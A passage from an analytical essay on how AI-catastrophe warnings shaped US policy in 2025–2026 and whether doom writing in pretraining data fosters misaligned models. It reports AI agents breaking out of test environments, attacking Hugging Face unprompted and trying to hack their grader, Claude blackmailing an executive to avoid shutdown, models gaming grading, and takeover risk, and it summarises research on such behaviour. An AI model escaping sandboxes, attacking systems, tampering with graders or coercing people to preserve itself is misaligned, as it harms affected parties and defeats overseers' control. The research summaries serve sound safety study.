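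The first commenter to reply pointed out that most people they knew with short timelines thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037. Hardly anyone expected a disaster by 2028, so its absence would tell them little. This is a good objection to the date, but it also shows how badly public impressions can differ from what forecasters believe, because the most startling forecasts tend to spread furthest. Officials who have heard only of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario with an unusually fast timeline, could reasonably conclude in 2028 that the experts had been wrong.

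Forecasters have also often underestimated AI's abilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, put the chance at about 2 percent, and AI experts at about 9 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

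This makes it hard to dismiss the warnings by saying that AI has stalled, and it makes Valentine's condition less likely to be met. It doesn't show that the pessimists are right about catastrophe. Those forecasts were about capabilities, and a moderate who expects powerful AI to arrive soon and be mostly safe could have got them right as easily as a pessimist. Rapid progress without disaster could even make the pessimists less credible to officials who thought the pessimists were predicting death at about this level of ability.

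## Alarm in the policy debate since late 2025

In August 2025 the White House's AI adviser mocked "Doomer narratives". By December 2026 the White House was setting deadlines for AI companies to hire outside auditors, and two members of Congress had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The pessimists had expected blunt warnings to win this kind of attention. But it is hard to tell how much they achieved, because by then many other people were also warning of the danger, some of them inside the AI companies, and AI systems had begun to break out of their test environments.

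### The reception of the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a New York Times bestseller soon after it came out in September 2025. Reviewers disagreed about its argument. David Shariatmadari wrote in the Guardian that the case was clear but its conclusions were hard to accept. Jacob Aron wrote in New Scientist that the argument was superficially appealing but fatally flawed. Adam Becker, in the Atlantic, accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares were sincere but thought they had failed to make a scientific case.

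The book's effect on government is harder to trace. Soares had collected endorsements from national security professionals before publication, but federal policy didn't immediately shift toward the book's position. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

When Congress did take an interest the following September, lawmakers were responding to warnings from Anthropic's staff rather than to the book. Solender (2026) quoted about ten of them in the Axios article *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, and none mentioned the book. This is weak evidence that the book had little influence, because the article was about the staff's warnings, and a lawmaker who had read the book a year earlier might have taken those warnings more seriously because of it.

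### The summer of 2026

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by MPR News.

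In the OpenAI incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and the attack had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack the system grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the incident gave people a real example of what pessimists had described in theory.

In July, before the September episode began, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

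### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

On September 8, 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, but didn't call it fake.

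Coxon also wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. In his post in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Leahy and Alfour had made a similar accusation in 2023, but Coxon had worked alongside the people he was describing. He didn't name them, though, and some executives had already been frank, including Amodei, who had made his 25 percent estimate public a year earlier.

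Less than an hour and a half after Coxon's first post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. (The timing comes from X post IDs, which encode when each post was sent.) He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

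Other employees soon supported Coxon. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate", and his colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the moment called for "extreme caution".

None of these people declared doom near-certain. Coxon and Marks said it could happen, and Hubinger's figure was consistent with a nearly 90 percent chance that humanity would survive the decade. Many listeners still found the warnings shocking, perhaps because they came from people building the technology.

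By September 13 Coxon's first post had 169 million views. When Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, his post saying safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" drew about 6 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, and his warning that "the world is in peril" drew roughly one million.

Paddo attributes the difference to the replies. Colleagues had met the earlier resignations with silence, but this time senior people confirmed the claim and one of them gave a number. Hubinger replied quickly, which makes this explanation plausible but doesn't show how far the post would have spread without him. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, relays other explanations from colleagues at Fortune. The Hugging Face attack had made people more anxious about AI, and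 many were already worried about jobs and data centres' energy use. Coxon also gave a round of media interviews, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take him seriously.

Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade. That seems right for the staff who spoke up after Coxon, though the July letter had already shown them that others shared their concern. As Bensinger's survey would suggest, the insiders who joined in said that the danger was serious, not that doom was certain.

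### Amodei's response

On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He also told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), that the industry had lied for too long about the risks. Eight months earlier he had blamed the political backlash on some of the people who warned loudest about AI.

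Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for his change of mind. First, he thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second reason was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

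He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which is the only step Anthropic committed to. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

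Amodei and Coxon agreed more about the danger than about how to respond to it. Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, while Coxon had suggested that the companies might need to accept a much greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving their models' capabilities.

Paddo's conclusion that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing" is too harsh. In October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had employee-like access to the company. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. This is a much smaller step than stopping a training run, but it lets outsiders check what the company is doing.

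The essay only partly supports the pessimists. Amodei now wanted to slow down, but he still thought the idea had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He said an extra year or two would be valuable now because current models offer so much to study. By his own account, new evidence persuaded him, not the earlier calls for a pause. People don't always know what changed their minds, and the head of an AI company has reasons not to credit its critics. But he named two specific events, both recent.

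Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that two other company leaders, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably to the essay. Altman also said that, because of concerns about AI safety, OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026.

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what people do. This is a good objection to an unconditional claim that everyone will die, but it applies much less to the book's conditional claim, which also makes the outcome depend on human choices.

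### Congress and the White House react

Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post. Soares had once cited Cruz as a politician who treated AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department, spoke on television about a bill to regulate AI's "catastrophic risks". Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

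Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. According to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’: U.S. lawmakers call for new rules* (2026), the reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI companies' staff, and it included lawmakers who don't often argue forcefully about AI. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

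Work on some of the bills that lawmakers promoted began before the episode. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, had said in July that he had been working on the bill Cruz mentioned "for quite a while". Sanders was already drafting his. Coxon therefore can't have given these lawmakers the idea, though he did give them a better moment to promote their plans.

The people with the most power over the agenda were unmoved. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the warnings of extinction were overstated. He said AI companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also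 acknowledged a need for some regulation, but gave no specifics and blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces".

Trump's party was less united than usual. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to begin by regulating itself. The lawmakers' concern didn't commit them to a ban, and several senators said their party's policy lunch on September 15 hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth.

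One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who come with "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. The pessimists' critics describe the same loss of credibility, but Coxon had said only that AI *could* kill everyone. This lawmaker found even that extreme, so softer wording may not protect a speaker as well as moderates hope. The lawmaker still thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a special committee on it, much as the invented legislator who heard a near-certain warning could distrust the messenger and still want action.

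### Sceptical reactions

Many critics attacked the speakers' motives. Tenbarge's *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026) described a billionaire campaign to profit from panic and cited reports that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, though Axios put it at four months. The science writer Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) called extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it': Republicans scoff at apocalyptic AI warnings* (2026) reported that some Republicans dismissed the warnings as a money grab and trusted the technology more than the companies making it.

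The suspicion lasted into October, when Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain about his "alarmist approach" before Anthropic's planned sale of shares. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* that Moreno called Amodei's comments "panic-inducing".

The financial version of this charge is weak against Coxon because he gave up his equity when he left, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Sceptics also discovered that the Wall Street Journal had published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, but people who want publicity often brief a newspaper in advance. Listeners had more reason to wonder about the motives of Hubinger and Amodei, who still worked for a company that was trying to raise money.

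Yudkowsky and Soares have the opposite problem. MIRI sells no AI, so it is hard to accuse it of advertising a product, but the public can't assume that its staff know what is happening inside the companies. Insiders' warnings are more believable because of what they know, but less so because the companies pay them. Someone like Coxon, who has just left and given up money to do it, still has an insider's knowledge but no longer draws the salary.

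Karpf objected to Amodei's remedy more than to his alarm. He agreed that commercial incentives could push companies into a race to the bottom, but he didn't want the industry to police itself, least of all led by the company winning the race. A person can therefore reject Amodei as a messenger and still want stricter rules than he proposed.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon hadn't told people what to do, a complaint the psychological research would support. Coxon had mentioned a temporary ban, which suggested that governments or companies could act, but a frightened reader had no obvious way to help bring one about.

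### Bills, promises and deadlines

Sanders unveiled his Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would also pause advanced AI development and prohibit systems with certain "precursor" traits. That November, an article in the magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

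Of everything that followed Coxon's resignation, this bill comes closest to what MIRI wants. It has no legal force, because Congress hasn't passed it.

On September 29, about two weeks after Trump's "hoax" posts, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, and an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to do the same, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* in November. The accord's title therefore doesn't show that the president had accepted the pessimists' argument.

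The accord is voluntary. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Legally binding? |
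|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September, not passed | Only if it becomes law |
| White House accord | Signed on September 29 | No |
| Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Six companies have agreed; due December 31 | No |
| Minimum standards for internal controls | Due January 31, 2027 | No |
| Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Announced in October and November | No |

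A company that misses the December deadline will break a promise to the president, which could hurt the company even though it breaks no law. But the accord is much closer to Johnson's proposal that companies regulate themselves than to a halt. In under three months, alarm had moved the administration from ridicule to an accord based on supervised promises, but the companies could still build more powerful models.

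### Christiano's warning

In November Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worried that training rewards AI models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Forbes Australia reported the speech in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell*. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

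Christiano had spent years disagreeing with Yudkowsky about how hard alignment is, and in 2022 he put the risk of losing control to AI at around 20 percent. "High risk" could mean 20 percent or 80 percent, so the speech doesn't show whether or how much his estimate had changed. The three-year deadline is more striking, and it makes the warning easier to test than an undated one. Sceptics will remember the warning if 2029 ends without a takeover.

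He spoke after the accord, so his warning can't have helped bring it about and matters more for what officials do next. A lawmaker who had dismissed Yudkowsky as a lone eccentric would now have to explain why one of Yudkowsky's best-known critics was frightened too. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause and a ban.

### Whose alarm did the work

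The pessimists' best evidence is the Sanders bill. Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt in TIME in 2023, when hardly any politician would have repeated the idea, and in 2025 he and Soares made the case against building superintelligence to a mass readership. Three years after the TIME article, Sanders was drafting a ban, and he had begun before anybody had heard of Coxon. Other campaigners also wanted a ban, so the pessimists can't claim all the credit, but they had argued for it longer and more publicly than most.

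Predictions of near-certain doom may also have made other people sound reasonable. Hubinger's 10 percent chance of extinction is a striking figure for a company's alignment lead to give, but it looks moderate beside 99.5 percent. The contrast could have made it easier for him to speak or for a senator to listen, though neither he nor any of the lawmakers quoted in the press said so. Years of hearing about certain doom might instead have made some officials slower to believe a smaller number.

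Judging by the insiders' own history, the pessimists deserve only indirect credit for alarming them. Coxon first read about the danger at school, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, according to ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026). Bostrom's book drew on Yudkowsky's ideas about AI, but it didn't declare doom near-certain. Yudkowsky can deserve credit for arguments that reached people like Coxon through a calmer writer, but he would deserve just as much if he had never announced that everyone was going to die.

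The first argument for the moderate insiders is how quickly lawmakers responded. Within days of Coxon's and Hubinger's posts, dozens had called for action, including some who had rarely taken part in the debate. The book had been on sale for a year without prompting a comparable response.

A lower figure can also have more influence if people are more likely to believe it. Suppose a legislator treats any stated risk as either about right or worthless. If she gives Hubinger's 10 percent a 60 percent chance of being about right, it adds 6 percentage points to her own estimate of the risk. If she gives Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent a 5 percent chance, it adds about 5 points. Hubinger's figure will raise her estimate more whenever she finds it at least ten times as believable as Yudkowsky's. The 2023 statement on extinction may have been more persuasive for the same reason, since it gave no figure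 and Sunak quoted it because of who had signed.

But insiders with moderate messages had often failed too. Leike and Sharma had both worked on safety at leading companies, and neither said that doom was certain. If a measured claim from a credible insider were enough, the reaction should have come in May 2024 or February 2026.

| | Before the summer of 2026 | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-certain warnings from outside the companies | TIME article and book: wide publicity, some ridicule, no federal ban | Hard to isolate, because insiders were speaking at the same time |
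| Less certain warnings from inside them | Leike and Sharma: about 6 million and 1 million views, little political response | Coxon and Hubinger: 169 million views, dozens of lawmakers |

The change along the bottom row suggests that events made a difference. Between February and September, AI became more capable and attacked real computer systems without instructions, and more than a thousand employees asked for help in slowing down. As far as the public could see, senior colleagues also endorsed Coxon in a way they hadn't endorsed Sharma. The break-outs may partly explain this too, since Amodei cited one as a reason for changing his own mind.

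The comparison in the top right of the table would settle the argument, but nobody can make it. If Soares had gone on television in September 2026 and no insider had spoken, he might have won the same audience because of the Hugging Face attack, or lawmakers might have waited for someone from the industry to confirm what he said.

The pessimists probably did more than the insiders to put a ban on superintelligence into a bill. Events and credible insiders probably did the most to make other lawmakers pay attention that September, and they probably contributed more to the White House accord than the book did. The warnings that got the widest hearing didn't give a probability of doom close to 100%, so nothing in the episode suggests that such a number was necessary.

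Pessimists can still say that the moderate insiders achieved the wrong goal. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, Amodei asked for a slower race, and the White House obtained promises about auditors. MIRI has long argued that this kind of compromise won't prevent extinction. The insiders drew more attention in one month than the pessimists had in years, but neither group has yet persuaded a government to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

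## Whether warnings of doom help to bring it about

Some critics say warnings of AI catastrophe have made matters worse by drawing founders and money into AI, advertising AI companies' products, and giving AI models examples of betrayal to learn from. Amodei made a version of this charge in January 2026, when he said the belief that doom is inevitable is self-fulfilling. Most of these objections apply to anyone who says AI could become powerful enough to kill everyone, whatever probability they give.

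### How warnings drew people into the race

On February 3, 2023, Sam Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman also said that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, though *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that this remark could be read as trolling.

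Altman knows why he helped start OpenAI, so that part of his tweet deserves some weight. He was much less able to rank everyone who has sped up AI, and he may have enjoyed embarrassing a critic.

Evidence about how the leading companies were founded supports a weaker version of his claim. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a 2010 conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. One founder, Shane Legg, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. OpenAI's founders were responding to Google's purchase of DeepMind and feared a Google monopoly. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. The email later came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

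The former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic in 2021 reasoned in much the same way. The company describes itself as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. Musk signed the March 2023 letter asking companies to pause, and founded xAI, a rival to OpenAI, the same year.

Yudkowsky's near-certainty can't explain most of this. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all existed before MIRI published his gloomiest statements in late 2021. Their founders believed that AI would be extremely powerful and might be dangerous, but they could have learned that from someone who thought doom was much less likely. Some of Yudkowsky's early influence didn't come from warnings, since he started out wanting to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible.

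On a podcast in early 2023, he said that after OpenAI's creation he had cried alone late at night and thought, "We will not rise above", according to *Open AI Dangerous Technology*. People can help to cause things they hate, so his grief doesn't refute Altman. But it is unclear how much later AI would have arrived without him. Researchers with no connection to MIRI made the breakthroughs in neural networks that attracted Google, and big technology companies had plenty of commercial reasons to pursue them.

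### When "it had better be us" makes sense

The founders' argument depends on how much safer they expect to be than their rivals. Suppose a new company has a 20 percent chance of taking the lead from a careless rival, but adds one percentage point to everyone's risk of death by speeding up the race. If the careless company has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone if it leads, and the careful one has a 15 percent chance, starting the new company lowers the risk by three points and raises it by one, so it looks like a good idea.

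Suppose the two probabilities are 99 and 97 percent. Starting the company would then reduce the risk by only 0.4 points while still adding one point. Someone who believes that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence has little reason to build it first, so the book's conditional message is less likely than a moderate warning to encourage people to found AI companies.

Fatalism about *whether* anyone will build superintelligence has the opposite effect. A founder who thinks it will arrive on the same date whatever they do can ignore the extra point of risk, and then even 0.4 points is a reason to join. MIRI calls its efforts to stop AI "very unlikely to save us", which could encourage this reasoning in someone who doesn't oppose building it. Altman's email shows that people could reach the same conclusion years before MIRI made that statement.

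Listeners may also believe only half of a warning. A government could accept that superintelligence would bring enormous power, reject the claim that nobody could control it, and decide to build it before its enemies do. Yudkowsky worried about this in 2021. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a forum discussion, lists Altman's tweet and *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, as possible cases. Aschenbrenner took the dangers of superintelligence seriously and still urged America to build it before China. He didn't think doom was nearly certain, and his argument would make little sense if he had.

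### Whether extinction sells AI

After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, several writers revived an older complaint that predictions of extinction are good for business. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, published in Fortune, Serazio (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both interested in selling shares to the public at enormous valuations. He argued that companies worth that much need an extraordinarily powerful product, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. People who believe AI could wipe out civilisation, he suggested, will also believe it can handle routine office work.

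Serazio, a professor of communication, accepts that the danger may be real, but he thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not the speakers intend it.

His own research gives some reason to doubt this. He studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. These themes have little to do with extinction, and companies presumably have some idea of what appeals to customers. Investors might respond differently, but Lennard (2026) acknowledged in the Intercept article *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI stocks had fallen in the days around the warnings. A few days of share prices can't settle the question, but a successful sales pitch should have raised them.

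Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, prominent critics of the AI industry, object to an ideology they think doomers and boosters share. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes a passage from Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* that calls the two groups "two sides of the same coin". In their view, both groups believe that AI's development is inevitable, that AI will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will be beneficial in the end if we handle it well. Bender and Hanna think there is little or no evidence for the doom scenarios.

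That is a fair description of some AI executives. It fits MIRI badly, because MIRI thinks a halt is unlikely but possible and spends its money campaigning for one. Even if the evidence for the scenarios is thin and the forecast is false, the people making it could still be sincere.

The charge that warnings of doom are a sales tactic is weakest against people such as Coxon, who wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and MIRI's staff. They have no product to sell and have suggested bans. A company might boast that its product is dangerously powerful, but asking the government to ban it would be strange. The charge is stronger against Altman and Amodei, because their companies would go on selling AI during the slowdown they asked for.

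This answers the charge about motives better than the charge about effects. If Serazio is right that people can advertise AI by accident, Yudkowsky could be doing it too. Researchers could test this by showing some potential customers or investors a warning about extinction and others a dull article about AI, then comparing how much each group spends.

Companies sometimes choose examples because they are frightening. Willison (2026) quoted a member of Anthropic's alignment team on an experiment in which Claude, the company's model, resorted to blackmail. The researcher said the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". This was deliberate persuasion, but probably not marketing, since policymakers might regulate the company.

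If warnings of extinction do help sell AI, a moderate estimate of the risk probably helps more than near-certainty does. A company benefits most when people believe that its technology is immensely powerful and that it is the right company to handle the danger. People can believe both if they put the risk at 10 percent, but at 99 percent they would expect even the most careful company to cause human extinction.

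### Whether extinction hides present harms

Lennard argued that talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the harm AI already does. She also argued that the timing of the executives' warnings was suspicious, because they came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence in their experiments that headlines about extinction make readers less concerned about present harms. But Lennard's complaint was about powerful people, and a legislature can hold only a limited number of hearings. An executive who would rather discuss 2030 than this year's electricity bills may succeed in changing the subject even if the public stays worried about both.

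Some politicians have taken up both causes. Bernie Sanders, who introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, had already called in December 2025 for a moratorium on new AI data centres. A worldwide halt would also reduce the demand for data centres, so people who fear extinction and people who dislike a data centre nearby can support some of the same laws.

Near-certainty could matter more here than it does for sales. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent still has good reason to care about biased algorithms and polluted water, because they should expect a 90 percent chance of living with them. But someone who expects everyone to be dead within ten years might reasonably see those problems as minor. The pessimists are therefore more open to the charge of neglecting present harms than the executives Lennard was criticising, though they have much less power over those harms.

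### What models learn from text about AI

During pretraining, language models learn to predict vast amounts of text, including science fiction about murderous robots, research papers about deceptive AI and much of Yudkowsky's online writing. If most AIs in that text betray people, a model playing the part of an AI might do the same. Companies then use further training, called post-training, to turn the models into helpful assistants.

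Alex Turner, who had criticised the "dignity" framing in 2022, described this danger in a March 2025 essay, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. He argued that training a model to predict essays that forecast bad goals in advanced AI makes the model more likely to adopt those goals. He called for researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on a small scale, and then for an AI company to try them on a large scale.

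Turner's essay proposed experiments but did not report any. A reader suggested training a small model on documents like Yudkowsky's writing to see whether it became less aligned. The reply was that similar evidence already existed, and that it would be more interesting to scatter "doom text" through the pretraining data and see whether the effect stayed strong. Turner described self-fulfilling misalignment as still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

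*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled study. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), varying the material about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of keywords to remove nearly everything about AI, which was about 9 percent of the pretraining data. They trained others on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faced a tempting choice and either betrayed people or behaved well.

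The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether what the models had learned carried over to new situations.

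Finally, the models went through identical post-training, which included examples of safe behaviour. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned answer. The last column gives the results when the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read | Matching questions | Textbook questions | Matching questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
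| Web text with most AI content removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Added stories of bad AI, throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Added stories of bad AI, only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Added stories of good AI, throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Added stories of good AI, only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Training on text about AI clearly affected models' answers, and some of the effect survived post-training. The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. Spreading bad examples throughout training raised misaligned answers by only six points on the matching questions and not at all on the textbook ones. After post-training, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

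The bad examples did lasting harm when they came late in training. When they were placed in the final 1 percent of training before post-training, the model chose the misaligned answer 43 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

These models are far smaller than the ones companies sell, and choosing between two answers is much simpler than acting in the world. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, because of the cost, and left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on. The direction of the results is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

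### Whether essays about doom are to blame

Neither Turner nor Tice and colleagues tested the effect of essays declaring doom near-certain. The invented documents included mock research papers, news articles and science fiction, all describing what an AI did in a particular situation rather than arguing that alignment will probably fail. The keyword filter caught any document that mentioned MIRI, but it also caught documents about OpenAI, HAL 9000, large language models and a robot that finds land mines, so the filter's effect could have come from any of these.

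The amount of text matters too. One percent of the pretraining data was about five billion tokens, or roughly 38,000 books of 100,000 words each. Even the late addition was equivalent to almost 4,000 books, which is more than Yudkowsky has written. Tice and colleagues don't know whether larger models would need proportionally more text or could learn the same habits from a fixed amount.

The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that anything its members write is "a drop in the ocean" and that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude cheated more on tasks after being trained on fake documents about its habit of cheating. Ordinary post-training removed most of the effect. Tice and colleagues' later study makes this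 less reassuring, because its late examples still had an effect after post-training, though that post-training was simpler than a leading company's.

A footnote in AI Futures Project's article cites an expert who worries more about text on a *specific* AI model, because a later model might identify with that model. On that view, a safety paper about Claude's misbehaviour would be more dangerous than an essay about AI in general. A reader of the article added that an AI may fall back on characters from its pretraining in situations that post-training didn't cover.

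Anthropic found something similar when it investigated why Claude had resorted to blackmail in an experiment. Claude controlled a fictional company's email system and discovered a plan to shut Claude down and evidence of an executive's affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in up to 96 percent of trials, as Rogelberg reported in *‘Maybe me too’* (2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the model's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, which didn't prepare it to act on its own. It seemed to treat the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behave as it expected an AI in one to behave. In a related test, the model behaved worse when researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude.

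In a post on X about the findings, Anthropic blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Musk replied, "So it was Yud's fault?", referring to Yudkowsky, and then added, "Maybe me too." Kutasov and colleagues thought the model had most likely learned to expect such behavior from AI by reading science fiction. They didn't test how removing any particular author's work would affect the model, so their study gives no reason to single out Yudkowsky.

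A model trained on claims that AIs will almost always betray people might still learn to treat betrayal as more likely than a model trained on claims that they occasionally will. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models on two versions of the same essays, one putting the risk at 10 percent and the other at 99 percent. Until someone does, the charge of helping to bring about doom applies as much to novelists and moderate safety researchers as to the pessimists.

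### Remedies that need no silence

AI companies can deal with this problem without asking anyone to stop writing. They could filter the most harmful text out of the training data, but Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples helped much more, and that filtering brought little further benefit once those were added. The good examples worked even when the researchers added them in the last 1 percent of training, so a company could apply the method to a model it had already built. Adding the examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

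Kutasov and colleagues had similar success with real versions of Claude. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AIs behaving admirably, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Training on a small set of conversations in which the model gave users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas worked even better, and almost eliminated misbehavior in these tests.

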